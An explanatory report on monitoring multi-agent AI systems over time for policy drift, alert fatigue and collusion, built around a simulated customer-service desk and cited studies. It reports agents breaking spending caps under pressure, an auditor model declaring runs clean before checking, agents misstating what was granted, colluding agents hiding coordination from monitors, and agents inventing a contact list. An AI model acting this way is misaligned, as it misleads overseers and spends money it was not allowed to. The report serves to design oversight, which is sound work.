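# Monitoring multi-agent AI systems over time for policy drift, alert fatigue and collusion

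## Agents, decisions and the records they leave

Companies have begun to hand routine decisions to artificial intelligence, such as whether to refund a customer, approve a purchase or change a price. One program may make hundreds of these decisions in a day, and several programs may deal with the same customers and spend from the same budget. Monitoring such a system over time means recording what the programs do and searching the record for patterns that no single decision shows. This is needed because a system can go wrong even when each decision is acceptable on its own. The rule the programs apply can shift gradually until it no longer matches the one their owner wrote (policy drift). The people who receive warnings can stop reading them (alert fatigue). Programs that deal with one another repeatedly can come to favour one another at someone else's expense (collusion).

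### A service desk with six agents

Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, simulated several pieces of office work to study how AI programs fail when they share it. This section uses their customer-service desk as an example. Five programs answer customers, covering general support, retention (keeping customers who threaten to leave), billing, service recovery (making amends after something went wrong) and escalated complaints. Each may grant a credit of up to $20 without approval. A sixth program, in finance, reviews every larger request and has instructions to refuse by default. The employee handbook limits each customer to $40 in credits per quarter. The example here also includes a manager, who is not in the study. The manager gets an alert each time a request reaches finance and can stop the payment.

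Each of the six programs is an agent, an AI system that takes actions rather than only answering questions. Agents are usually built on a language model, which is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more of it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, counts a system as an agent if it works in a loop, planning a step, acting, observing what happened and then repeating. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) treats agency as a matter of degree, with little of it in a system that mainly predicts or classifies. The support program is therefore an agent in this sense because it can make payments, while a chatbot that explains the refund rules is not.

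A multi-agent system is a set of agents whose actions affect one another, even if they don't communicate directly. At the service desk, a payment by the support agent changes what the billing agent should do next week, and the only link between the two may be a shared list of payments. The agents can also share an underlying model. In the simulation, all six run on the same language model, but each has its own role description, targets, memory and tools. One organisation may run all the agents, or several organisations may each run some. Such systems are still less common than the literature might suggest. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, banks and start-ups in mid-2026 and found that many organisations have several agents but few deliberately connect them.

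On a hypothetical Monday at this desk, a customer writes at nine that her parcel came late, and the support agent grants her $15. It could have looked up her earlier credits first, but in the simulation a look-up takes six minutes, and most tickets allow between six and ten. At eleven the retention agent proposes offering $35 to a man who is about to cancel. That is above its limit, so the request goes to the finance agent and the manager's phone buzzes. The finance agent refuses. At three the first customer returns with a disputed charge, and the billing agent, which has no information about the morning's credit, grants her $10.

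Three decisions have now taken place. A decision is one completed action with a recordable outcome, and a refusal counts as much as a payment. The decision log records who acted, on what information, when, and with what result. The company's ledger, by contrast, contains the $15 and the $10 but not the refused $35, so nobody can use it alone to work out what share of requests the desk grants.

### From single payments to the whole log

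The $20 limit is a per-decision check, which passes or blocks a decision based on that decision alone. If *x* is the amount, the decision passes when *x* ≤ 20. The $40 cap needs a running-total check, which also applies to one decision at a time but uses a stored sum (or count) of earlier ones. If *S* is the sum of what the customer has already received this quarter, the decision passes when *S* + *x* ≤ 40.

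One run that Ma and colleagues describe shows the difference. A customer had received $15, $20 and $5 from the desk, which brought her exactly to the $40 cap. The billing agent then paid her another $10 and the service-recovery agent $15, for a total of $65. All five payments pass the $20 test, but a running-total check would have stopped the fourth. The simulated company had no such check, only a sentence in the handbook, and customers went over the cap in 47 of 60 runs. Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Policy Violations*, give a simpler invented example with the same structure, in which a purchasing agent with a limit of $100 per order and $250 per day places three orders of $90. They call a test of a single order "step-level" and a test that uses the full record of the work, in sequence, "trace-level". A running total is about the simplest trace-level test.

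But someone has to decide which quantity to add up and set a limit for it. Suppose the desk granted a credit in 40% of its cases in January and 50% in April, while no payment exceeded $20 and no customer's total exceeded $40. Neither check would flag anything. The change is visible only when many log entries from each month are compared, and it can't be traced to any single entry. Longitudinal monitoring is the statistical examination of a decision log over time and across agents to find patterns of this kind. Chan and colleagues call an effect "diffuse" when it is hard to observe in any one case and most apparent in aggregate. Their example is an agent that hires staff over a long period, whose bias might become clear only when many hires are compared, perhaps at many companies.

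A per-decision check tests whether the latest action was allowed. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) recommends also checking whether the sequence of actions is widening what the system can do, or making its work harder to reconstruct and undo. Sequences can be checked continuously or afterwards, when an investigator reviews stored histories; *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) calls the first "monitoring" and the second "auditing". Both detect problems later than a per-decision check, which can block a single payment, whereas a pattern across a thousand payments becomes visible only when most of the money has gone.

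### Drift, fatigue and collusion

In an office, a policy is a written rule, but in computer science an agent's policy is the rule it actually follows, meaning what it does, or how often it does it, in each kind of situation. That rule may not be written down, and observers can only infer it from the agent's behaviour. Policy drift concerns the gap between the written rule and the one the agent follows.

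Suppose the handbook allows a credit only for parcels that arrive at least five days late, so a parcel three days late should never receive one. In January the support agent gives a credit in 2% of such cases, in February in 10%, and in April in 30%. This is policy drift, in which the rule agents apply gradually moves away from the rule they were given, without anyone deciding to change it. An agent that ignores the $40 cap on its first morning has broken a rule, but this is not drift because the gap did not develop over time.

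If the company had lowered the threshold to three days on the first of March, payments might have risen in much the same way, but this would not be drift, because the agents would have been following the new written rule. It may be impossible to distinguish the two cases from the payments alone, without knowing who authorised which rule and from what date.

Drift is also different from a decline in accuracy. An agent that has become worse at reading delivery dates will pay some customers who do not qualify and turn away others who do. An agent whose rule has drifted may read every date correctly and still pay for the three-day delay, consistently and with a well-written justification. Some authors use "drift" for both. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) applies the term to a progressive worsening of behaviour, decision quality and coherence between agents, which it models in simulation. That is reasonable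 to study, but a measure of quality could stay level while the rule changed, so "policy drift" is better reserved for a change in the rule.

Alert fatigue is the decline in the attention people give to alerts or approval requests as these become frequent and mostly harmless. In her first week, the manager opens the customer's history at every alert and spends two minutes on it. She gets forty alerts a day, and thirty-nine of them are harmless. By the sixth week she clears each one in a few seconds, and a $35 credit goes through to a customer who has already had $60.

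The tired manager can still do the job, and she catches the same case when she sees it by itself on a quiet morning. A manager who had never learned to read a payment history would miss it even then, and would have missed it on her first day. Training would help the untrained manager, but the tired one needs fewer or better alerts. Reid and colleagues distinguish over-trust in automated output, scrutiny that declines under repeated requests for approval, and the longer-term loss of the skills that oversight requires. Fatigue may eventually lead to a lack of skill, but a reviewer can be fatigued while she still has the skill.

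Alert fatigue affects anyone whom a system repeatedly asks for approval, not only engineers watching dashboards. The service desk manager who approves spending can suffer from it, and so can customers if the billing agent asks for their consent each time it opens their account. After the tenth request, many customers will agree without reading, and the company's record of their consent will mean little.

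Collusion is coordination between agents that benefits them, or improves the scores their owner has assigned to them, and harms the party they should serve or compete for. Suppose the company marks the finance agent down for every complaint about its refusals. The retention agent stops passing on these complaints, and the finance agent approves 90% of the retention agent's large requests after a glance, but only 50% of comparable requests from billing after a full review. Both agents' scores improve, but the company is worse off. This is close to what Ma and colleagues define as reciprocal approval collusion, in which two agents, without being instructed to collude, treat each other's requests more favourably over a series of approvals than they treat similar requests from third parties. They describe this risk but do not test it. The comparison with third parties is essential to the definition,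 because a finance agent that approves everyone's requests without proper review is a bad control but is not colluding.

Agents can work closely together without colluding. The retention agent might tell the finance agent what a customer has already received, so that the company does not pay twice. The retention agent's requests might also win approval more often because they come with better evidence. Whether a pattern counts as collusion depends on who loses by it and whether the requests are really comparable. Reid and colleagues use words such as "colluding" to describe a pattern of behaviour and its effects, without implying intent. That definition is enough for monitoring, because logs record behaviour and effects.

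### Baselines, case mix and chance

The desk described earlier granted credits in 40% of cases in January and 50% in April. January is the baseline, the record of past behaviour with which later behaviour is compared. Rath uses the first 20 interactions of each simulated workflow as its baseline. A short early baseline is easy to collect, but if the agents were already misapplying the rule in those interactions, the baseline will include the error and the comparison will not detect it.

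The cases themselves may also have changed. Suppose that in January the desk handled 500 complaints about late parcels and granted 60% of them, and handled 500 disputed charges and granted 20%. It gave 300 credits for parcels and 100 for charges, or 400 in 1,000 cases. In April, during a courier strike, it handled 750 late parcels and 250 disputed charges and treated each kind exactly as before, giving 450 and 50 credits, or 500 in 1,000 cases. The overall rate rose from 40% to 50% although the desk applied the same rule. The kinds of cases that arrive in a period are its case mix, and a change in the mix can look just like drift until someone compares the rates for each kind of case separately.

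Chance can also mislead. If the figures had been 40 credits in 100 cases and then 50 in 100, an unchanged desk with an unchanged case mix would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, about one time in six. With 400 and then 500 credits in 1,000 cases, it would do so less than one time in 100,000. A difference is statistically significant when chance alone would rarely produce one at least that large, which by common convention means less than one time in twenty. Significance does not identify the cause of a difference, and the courier strike produces a highly significant one without any change in the agents' behaviour.

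Finally, a monitor has a false-alarm rate, the share of harmless cases that it flags. Even a rate of 1% can make most alerts false when few cases deserve attention. Suppose the desk makes 1,000 decisions a day, two of them deserve attention, and the monitor catches both. At a 1% rate, it will also flag about ten of the 998 harmless decisions, so about ten of the twelve alerts on the manager's phone will be false.

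## Why a check on one decision misses these failures

At the service desk, a check on each payment can work as designed and still miss all three failures. Some rules limit a sum or a sequence of actions, so no single log entry breaks them. A small change in how often agents approve something can't be seen in any one case. Collusion depends on how two agents' choices fit together, and each agent's choices can look normal alone. These problems need separate treatment because a stored total helps enforce a limit on a sum but doesn't detect a change in the approval rate, and no amount of data about one agent reveals an arrangement between two.

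### Rules about a sum or a sequence

Ma and colleagues built their simulated service desk to test whether a limit on total payments holds when different agents make the payments. In each run, one customer opens five tickets over twelve simulated days in the same quarter, and each ticket goes to a different agent. A language model plays the customer and is instructed to seek compensation from each agent without mentioning earlier payments. Each agent may pay her once, up to $20, so she can collect as much as $100. The $40 cap on her total is in a handbook that agents see only if they search for it. The ledger lists past payments but gives no total, and the system rejects messages in which one agent tells another what the customer has already received.

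The desk's scoring also rewards generosity. A customer's satisfaction score goes up by two points when her credit reaches a threshold of $10 to $15, and down by one point when she gets nothing. For two of the five paying agents, that score is the main target. All of this makes overspending likely, so the results are weak evidence of how often a real desk would overspend. They are better evidence of what a $20 check lets through when overspending happens.

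The researchers ran each of ten language models three times at each of two levels of performance pressure, for 60 runs in all. The customer's total passed $40 in 48 runs. In 47 of those, at least two agents had paid and every payment was within the $20 limit, which is the failure the study counts. Each model produced this failure in two to six of its six runs.

Missing information explains only part of this. In about two-thirds of the 48 runs, the agent whose payment broke the cap could already see the customer's earlier total. Only six of the 48 had searched the policy, and one acknowledged the cap. The agents that could see the total either didn't know about the cap or didn't apply it.

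Under strong pressure, the agents' instructions stressed performance, a dashboard showed the consequences of missed targets, and a manager sent warnings (139 of them, against none under mild pressure). The failure occurred in 26 of 30 runs under strong pressure and 21 of 30 under mild pressure. The average payout per customer was also higher, at $71.96 rather than $62.83, and agents looked up the payment history less often. The 95% interval for the increase in failures runs from about 3 to 30 percentage points, so its size is very uncertain. The study applied the three kinds of pressure together, so it can't show which of them mattered. It also had no desk without pressure, because the time limits and the satisfaction score applied in both conditions.

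The repair adds the running-total check that the original desk lacked. The software applies this check at the one point that all credits pass through, so it counts payments from every agent. The software also stops a payment if the amount is not a valid number or if the request omits the customer, the quarter or the agent's authority. In 20 new runs, no customer received more than $40.

Those 20 runs all used one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had broken the cap in only two of its six earlier runs. Even at that lower rate, 20 runs in a row without a breach would be very unlikely by chance. The repair should also work for the other nine models, because an agent can't make a payment that the software blocks. A running-total check is enough, without any statistics, if an organisation knows the limit in advance and can count the quantity it applies to.

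The diagnosis behind the repair came from an auditor, another language-model agent that reads the full record of a finished run. It gets the messages, the payments and all the company's policies, including documents that the agents never opened, but not the researchers' labels. Ma and colleagues tested it on 100 runs from five simulations, including the service desk. In 44 of these runs, the failure that the simulation was designed to provoke (a "seeded" failure) had occurred, and the auditor reported a problem in all 44. When other models were used as the auditor with the same instructions, DeepSeek V4 Pro also flagged all 44 and Kimi K2.6 flagged 41, but Grok 4.20 flagged only 18. Grok's traces show that it declared runs clean before the results of its own searches had come back.

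The auditor also reported problems in 33 of the other 56 runs. Those runs were free only of one particular failure, so this 59% is not a false-alarm rate. In one of them, the customer stayed under the cap, but an agent that could not change accounts recorded several concessions as granted, including a fixed price, and the customer later heard that they "remain in place". An auditor is right to report this. To calculate a false-alarm rate, someone would have to establish independently which of the 56 runs had nothing wrong with them. The researchers discuss four of the findings in detail, and a language model that reviewed 37 findings on these runs supported every one, but neither review establishes which runs had no problems.

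When the auditor read the 20 runs of the repaired desk, it filed findings on nine, and the researchers judged five of these to be related risks. The recurring problem was that finance refused a request and another agent then paid it under its own $20 authority. The new check passed the payment because the customer's total stayed below $40. But the payment broke a rule about a sequence of decisions, because nobody else should grant a request once finance has refused it. Software could enforce this rule too, but only after someone had thought to write it down.

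A sequence of permitted steps can break other rules in the same way. In another simulation, an employee's assistant puts a planning question to a specialist in personnel, finance or security. The specialist is allowed to read the full record and the assistant is allowed to pass on the answer, but the employee is allowed to see only part of the record. Restricted details reached the employee in 70 of 90 runs. After a fix attached the employee's identity and permissions to each request, this happened in none of 20 runs.

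A third simulation follows a discount that one finance manager favours but nobody has approved. As word of the discount passes through summaries and sales records, the caveat that it is unapproved tends to disappear. In 38 of 150 runs, the email to the customer misstated whether the company had approved the discount or submitted it for approval. A stricter check before sending still let 3 of 20 such emails through, because there was no authoritative record of the decision to compare them with. The remaining simulations concern reviewers who defer to a powerful colleague and contracts that go to a reviewer without access to the relevant policy. Across all five repairs, the targeted failure occurred in 3 of 100 new runs, all in the discount case.

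People who approve actions one at a time have the same difficulty. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who lets an agent send an auditor only summary totals. The agent builds a file from raw invoice rows and then asks permission to send it. The recipient and the file name are both in order, but the request is wrong because of how the agent made the file several steps earlier.

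The study asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse such requests. With an ordinary prompt describing the next action, the volunteers approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests. Those who also saw the exact action, the user's original instruction and a full log in time order still approved 39 of 120, about a third. A display that linked the request to the relevant earlier steps reduced this to 29, though the drop from 39 could be due to chance. A third of the unsafe requests were visibly wrong even without the history, and the study doesn't break down the ordinary prompt's results by type, so these figures may understate or overstate how much reviewers need the history to spot a cumulative violation.

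### Small changes in a rate

The auditor in these simulations reads one run at a time, so it can find a broken cap but would miss a desk that has become slightly too generous over six months.

Suppose the handbook allows a credit for damaged goods and leaves the agents to judge from a photograph and a description whether the damage is real. A thorough investigation afterwards can establish which credits were wrong. Wrongful approvals rise from 2% of decisions in January to 3% in June, but the extra ones in June look the same as those in January. If the desk had a check that could recognise them, it would already have blocked the wrongful approvals in January.

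A single decision is also weak evidence of which rate applies. A wrongful approval is 1.5 times as likely at a desk with a 3% rate as at one with a 2% rate. If a manager thinks there is a 10% chance that the desk has drifted from 2% to 3%, one wrongful approval should raise that estimate to about 14%, and one correct decision should lower it by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

So she has to count, and two conventions determine how many decisions she needs. A 5% significance level means an unchanged desk should set off the alarm no more than one time in twenty, and 80% power means a desk that really has moved to 3% should set it off four times in five.

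Among *n* decisions, an unchanged desk will make 0.02*n* wrongful approvals on average. The count varies by chance, with a standard deviation (its typical distance from the average) of √(0.02 × 0.98 × *n*), or 0.140√*n*. To keep false alarms to one in twenty, she sets the alarm line 1.645 standard deviations above the average. A desk at 3% makes 0.03*n* wrongful approvals on average, with a standard deviation of 0.171√*n*, and it will cross the line four times in five if its average lies 0.84 standard deviations above the line. The distance between the two averages, 0.01*n*, must therefore cover both margins:

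0.01*n* = (1.645 × 0.140 + 0.84 × 0.171)√*n* ≈ 0.374√*n*

This gives √*n* ≈ 37.4 and *n* ≈ 1,400. In 1,400 decisions, the unchanged desk makes about 28 wrongful approvals and the drifted desk makes about 42. The alarm line is at about 37.

That figure is close to the best case. It assumes that she already knows the 2% precisely, looks only for a rise, and tests once. If she also has to estimate January's rate from a sample, she needs about 3,000 decisions from each period. If she repeats the test every week, false alarms accumulate, and she needs a method designed for repeated testing, such as the control charts discussed later. Smaller changes are much harder to detect. Finding a rise from 2% to 2.5%, for example, takes about 5,200 decisions. Someone also has to determine whether each approval was wrongful, which takes nearly 117 hours for 1,400 cases at five minutes each.

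Detecting drift also takes time. Twenty agents that each make 70 decisions a week supply 1,400 in one week, while one agent alone takes twenty weeks. Pooling their decisions is therefore much faster if the agents drift together. But if only one of the twenty moves from 2% to 3%, the pooled rate rises to just 2.05%, and detecting that takes roughly 490,000 decisions, or almost seven years of the whole desk's work. Watching that agent by itself would take only twenty weeks, but the manager would need to know which one to watch. And if half the agents become more generous while the other half become equally stricter, the pooled rate doesn't change.

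Agents that share a language model and similar instructions seem more likely to drift together, since a change to either affects all of them at once. The service desk results suggest more caution about assuming this when the models differ, because under the same rules some models broke the cap in a third of their runs and others in every run. It is sensible to examine both the pooled rate and each agent's own rate, although detecting a change in a single agent's rate will take much longer.

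### Choices that look normal alone

More data will not help if the problem is in how two agents interact. In a hypothetical example, two pairs each have a purchasing agent and a budget agent. In every round, each agent sends its partner a spending request and decides whether to approve the one it receives. After 100 rounds, the logs contain the following.

| Result of the round | Pair A | Pair B |
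|---|---:|---:|
| Both approve | 25 | 45 |
| Only the purchasing agent approves | 25 | 5 |
| Only the budget agent approves | 25 | 5 |
| Both refuse | 25 | 45 |

Each of the four agents approves exactly 50 of the 100 requests it receives. In pair A, one agent's decision doesn't help predict the other's. In pair B, when one agent approves, the other approves 90% of the time, and when one refuses, the other approves 10% of the time. The agents in pair B therefore both approve in 45 of the 100 rounds, which would almost never happen if they decided independently at these rates.

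A reviewer can identify pair B only by comparing the two agents' decisions side by side. A single entry isn't enough, because each approval may come with a plausible reason. A long record of one agent isn't enough either, because its approval rate could stay at 50% for years.

Even then, pair B may not be colluding. The two requests in a round might belong to the same project, so that good requests arrive together and weak ones do too. Telling these explanations apart requires comparing how each agent treats its partner's requests with how it treats equally good requests from others. Ma and colleagues define reciprocal approval by this comparison, and a later section uses it to detect reciprocal approval.

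Relying on the text of individual messages to find collusion is risky, because agents can collude without revealing it in what they write to each other. In experiments where colluding agents try to swing a vote, *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) reports that in 57% of attempts no colluder argued in public for the group's choice before the vote. The best monitor of the agents' public positions caught only 5% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. In one test environment, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) found in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* that agents put their coordination into words in the transcript in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes. These results come from settings built to produce collusion, so they don't indicate how common it is among working agents.

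### Would better checks on each decision be enough?

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for at least one kind of rule, replacing simple checks with a more capable model that reads each decision carefully can't catch these failures.

An assistant that arranges meetings may be allowed to reveal when its user is free, but not why she is busy at other times. Two possible versions of her week have the same free slots, but Monday's appointment is an ordinary meeting in the first and a confidential interview in the second. If the assistant offers Tuesday in the first version and Thursday in the second only because of that difference, its offers reveal information about the interview. Yet each offer names a slot that is free, and neither breaks a rule on its own.

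The rule forbids a certain difference between two runs, so a single run can never break it. A monitor that sees one run at a time and never flags an innocent run therefore can't flag any run, however capable it is. Pandey and colleagues asked nine language models to judge such a case. The models approved almost every action when they judged the actions one at a time, but they flagged the case when they saw the two runs together.

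The theorem is about confidential information, but its reasoning seems to apply to pair B. If each of the pair's approvals is acceptable on its own, a monitor that never flags an acceptable approval will flag none of them.

The proof still allows a per-decision check to prevent the failure if we accept false alarms. A check that strict would block a great deal of legitimate work. At the service desk, five agents can each pay a customer once, so a limit of $8 per payment would keep each customer within $40 without storing a running total. But the desk would have to refuse every $15 credit, even to customers who had received nothing else that quarter. An $8 credit would also fall short of the $10 to $15 that counts as a proper remedy in the simulation.

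A better-behaved model can reduce violations, but it can't apply a policy it has never seen. *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026) tested eight models in workflows where each agent had only its own department's policies, and found violation rates from about 14% to 98%. The violations were concentrated where data crossed from one department to another and the acting agent lacked the rules of the department the data came from. A cautious model may refuse when it is unsure, but it then completes somewhat less work.

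The objection is most promising if each check can read the history. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) proposes that before any critical action, software should compare the agent's permissions and budget with a shared, current record, and refuse the action if the agent is working from outdated rules. Hossain and colleagues tested a monitor that tracks which files an agent made from which sources. When the monitor could block actions, the share of unsafe actions that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. These checks act on one decision at a time, but they work because they read the log, so they belong with the running total rather than the $20 limit.

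They also work only if someone has decided what to track. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* describes an agent that has to rescue a failed physics simulation. The agent could loosen a tolerance, add numerical damping or drop a diagnostic, and any of these might help the run finish while hiding evidence of a real fault. A check could limit the total loosening, but only if someone had foreseen the need and set the limit.

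To catch a high rate of wrongful approvals, the manager could program the payment software to count them over the last 1,400 decisions and stop the next payment once the count reached 37. That would already be longitudinal monitoring, and the stopped payment might well be legitimate. The thirty-seventh wrongful approval is no worse than the first, so the count gives her a reason to investigate how the agents are deciding but doesn't show which payment to block.

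## What has to be recorded, and who can see it

The manager can count wrongful approvals over 1,400 decisions only if someone recorded each decision in enough detail to judge it months later. A usable log entry for the $35 credit that the finance agent refused on the hypothetical Monday might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent and principal | Finance agent, running copy 2, acting for the head of finance |
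| Model and prompt version | Model release of 4 March, instructions version 14, handbook version 6 |
| Information available | Customer's payment history as it stood at 11:02; handbook not opened |
| Messages | Retention agent's request and stated reason |
| Shared memory | Read a note about this customer that the support agent wrote on Friday |
| Outcome | Refused; the customer cancelled on Wednesday |
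| Reviewer's response | Alert sent 11:02:10, opened 11:09:31, cleared 11:09:35 without comment |

### What each field is for

Collusion is very hard to see unless agents and their principals (the people or organisations they act for) have lasting identities. In the earlier example, the finance agent approved 90% of the retention agent's large requests and 50% of comparable ones from billing. If the retention and billing agents had sent equal numbers of these requests through one shared account, the log would show a single requester with an unremarkable approval rate of 70%. Reid and colleagues warn that an organisation can lose track of who is answerable for an action when accounts are shared, or when an agent serves several people without recording whose task it is working on. They recommend giving each running copy of an agent a persistent identifier, so that investigators can tell which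 of several otherwise identical copies took an action.

The model and prompt version field helps distinguish policy drift from deliberate changes. It should give the date of each model release and each change to the instructions or the handbook, because a supplier can replace the model while the instructions and handbook stay the same. A jump in the payment rate on the day of a new release is probably due to the release, whereas a rise over months under the same model, instructions and handbook looks much more like drift, provided the case mix hasn't changed.

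Missing information can also look like drift. In an invented example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises a purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000 while the agent is still negotiating. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. Anyone who later compared the price with the current limit would conclude that the agent ignores limits, when it had applied an outdated one. The log therefore needs a copy of the information the agent had when it acted, or a reference to a version that nobody can overwrite. A link to the live account is not enough, because the account will have changed. This record also helps in checking for collusion, because it shows whether the retention agent's requests came with better evidence than the billing agent's.

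Messages between agents are worth keeping as possible evidence of collusion, even though the experiments described earlier show that colluding agents often write nothing incriminating. One reason is that they can help an investigator discover what agents have withheld. When the retention agent stops passing on complaints about finance, the log has no entry for the missing complaints, so an investigator can find the gap only by comparing the complaints customers made with the messages finance received. Reid and colleagues add that agents may signal through images, files or the timing of their actions, so a text log covers only some of the possible channels. They also advise developers to keep message content and monitors' scores out of the agents' training, because training on them would reward agents for evading the monitor.

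Agents can influence each other without sending messages. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. One of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts and asked another agent to look it up. That agent created an empty file whose name suggested it was an export of the list, and the others then treated the file as proof that the list was real. According to Reid and colleagues, the four agents spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. A record of who wrote the file, on what evidence, and who read it afterwards would have exposed the mistake much sooner.

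A false note at the service desk could do the same to the handbook's rule. If one agent writes that three-day delays now qualify for a credit and the other four read it, all five may start paying it in the same month. An investigator could see the drift in the payments but not how it spread. Without a record of what each agent read and wrote, it would be hard to tell a shared mistake from collusion or from a change in the underlying model.

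The outcome field has to record refusals as well as payments, along with what people learn later, such as an investigation's finding that the damage was not real. Without those later findings, wrongful approvals could rise from 2% to 3% unnoticed, and it would be difficult to show that suspected collusion had harmed anyone. These findings may arrive weeks after the decision, so the log should allow additions to an entry but no changes to what is already there.

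A log that stores only the word "approved" cannot show alert fatigue, because a manager who studies a customer's history for two minutes and one who clears the alert in four seconds produce the same entry. The log should record when the alert appeared, when the reviewer opened it and when the reviewer answered. A company can also use these times to work out whether reviewers are overloaded. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026), a catalogue of threats to such systems, points to two further gaps. Some approval systems carry out an action when nobody answers before a deadline, and the log should not count this as a person's approval. The log should also preserve what the reviewer saw, because a button labelled "Update customer record" may make a direct change to a live database.

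### How records fail

A company can log every decision and still have a record that nobody can use. Nguyen and colleagues construct an example in which 45 agents score job applicants for a year. The company wants acceptance rates for demographic groups to differ by less than 5 percentage points. The system-wide gap grows from 2.5 points in the first month to 6.8 in the twelfth, but each agent's gap stays between 2 and 5 points, so checks on individual agents raise no alarm.

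When investigators look for the cause, they can reconstruct only 4,800 of 10,000 decisions. Some logs are gone because of a 90-day deletion rule. The surviving ones are in three kinds of database, and what one agent's log calls "applicant_id" is "candidate_hash" in another's. The company stores demographic data separately, and 35% of attempts to match it to decisions fail. (Errors in linking records also affect a study of a wiki that a later section discusses.)

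This example is an illustration, not a measurement. Nguyen and colleagues used a generative AI model to draft about 1,700 candidate threats, which a certified specialist reviewed for plausibility. The example's details are also slightly inconsistent. A 90-day rule would leave three months of records at the end of the year, but in the example only the first six months are missing.

The example also doesn't explain how the overall gap can exceed every agent's own gap. This can happen only if some agents are stricter than others and the groups reach them in different proportions. Suppose one agent accepts 50% of group A and 46% of group B, while a stricter agent accepts 30% and 26%. Each has a gap of 4 points. If 60% of group A but only 40% of group B go to the lenient agent, the system as a whole accepts 42% of group A and 34% of group B, a gap of 8 points. The larger gap comes from how the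 system assigns applicants, so it can appear without either agent changing its rule. Finding the cause requires a record that links each applicant to the agent that handled them.

Early deletion most hinders the detection of slow changes. An agent that makes 70 decisions a week makes about 900 in 90 days, too few even for the earlier test that needed 1,400 with a known baseline. Without a known baseline, the test needs 3,000 decisions from each period, which would take this agent 43 weeks to make. Keeping monthly totals after deleting the entries is a compromise that takes little storage, but it preserves only the quantities someone thought to total, and nobody could go back and check whether January's approvals were right.

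Changing an agent's name can be as harmful as deleting its records. If the company replaces the support agent every month and gives each replacement a new name, no more than about 300 decisions will be recorded under any one name. Each new baseline will also include any drift the replacement inherited through shared notes or instructions. Giving several copies the same name causes the reverse problem, because a copy that drifts is averaged with others that don't. Agents can also start other agents, and Chan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that there were no methods for determining when this had happened. Linking each identity to its predecessor and to the person or agent that started it is a partial remedy, but it works only if the new agent is registered.

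Nguyen and colleagues describe several less visible faults. To save computing time, a company may keep detailed histories for some agents and minimal ones for others, which leaves the second group largely unwatched. Transmission delays can put events from different agents in the wrong order, so an investigator who suspects collusion can't tell which agent moved first. And if agents can write to the log that monitors them, an agent that has gone wrong could change the evidence.

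### The gap between organisations

The discussion so far has assumed that one company owns all the logs. In an online marketplace, however, each seller may run its own pricing agent. A seller can inspect everything its own agent does but sees only its rivals' public prices. If all the agents have stopped undercutting one another, each seller sees its own agent earning good margins. The marketplace operator sees every price but not the agents' instructions, models or reasoning. Chan and colleagues describe a similar division, in which the company that runs an agent generally has access to all its outputs, while the provider of an outside service sees only those that concern its service.

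Reid and colleagues call this a population-scale monitoring gap. Each participant may see everything its own agents do and still not see the wider pattern they belong to. The same problem arises when malicious instructions spread from agent to agent across several companies. Each company sees a small oddity, such as an unexpected request to an outside service, and has no reason to connect it with what the other companies see.

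Companies that want to investigate together may be unable to join their logs. To solve this, Reid and colleagues propose a shared identity system and records that each participant signs for its own agents. The signature is a cryptographic mark that only the holder of a key can make but anyone can check. It commits the participant to that version of events but doesn't prove that the recorded action took place.

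When pricing agents collude, sellers profit at their customers' expense, so sellers have little reason to hand over the evidence. Reid and colleagues therefore suggest that the marketplace's terms should make sharing it compulsory. Incident reporting has a similar weakness. Public databases mostly contain failures that became public anyway, and companies rarely report the subtler ones they find internally.

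The open internet has no marketplace operator to set terms, and it may be unclear how many parties are involved. Security researchers who examined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, could identify only around 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents, or almost 90 agents per person. A monitor that treated every account as independent could mistake one person's agents for those of many people.

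### Shared identifiers and reports, and the objections to them

Chan and colleagues propose agent identifiers, which would let the other party know whether it is dealing with an AI agent and which one. An identifier would also cover actions, such as a request to a booking site, which a watermark in a text or image does not. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, already does something similar for payments by letting the merchant and the banks recognise that an agent made a purchase.

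That works because a payment network can set rules for its members. For agents in general, Reid and colleagues find that the technical standards are mature but there is no trusted issuer of identities. They compare this with Let's Encrypt, a free automated service that issues security certificates to websites and helped make encrypted connections near-universal. Withdrawing an identity is also difficult without a central authority, so current schemes make credentials expire quickly, which is awkward for an agent that runs for months.

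The privacy objection is serious because a log detailed enough to reveal collusion also contains customers' complaints and purchases, and shows how fast each employee works. One partial remedy is to replace names with placeholders and store the key separately. Reid and colleagues recommend this for data that agents pass to one another, and it would suit logs too. A long series of entries about one unnamed customer may still identify her.

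Another reply is to record less. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026) proposes a permanent history of when each agent's state changes, for example to "under review", which would show who intervened without storing what the agents wrote to each other. This history might help with alert fatigue, but it seems of little use for deciding whether finance favors retention's requests over equally good ones from billing.

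Companies also want to protect commercial secrets. In a 2025 trial by Swift, the international bank-messaging network, 13 banks looked for fraud together by sharing patterns but not customer data. The trial is an encouraging precedent for detecting failures that every participant wants to stop. Collusion is harder to detect this way because sellers in a marketplace might be reporting on themselves, while the banks were looking for outsiders. A seller that chooses which patterns to share could leave out the incriminating ones, so an independent inspector would need the right to see the underlying entries.

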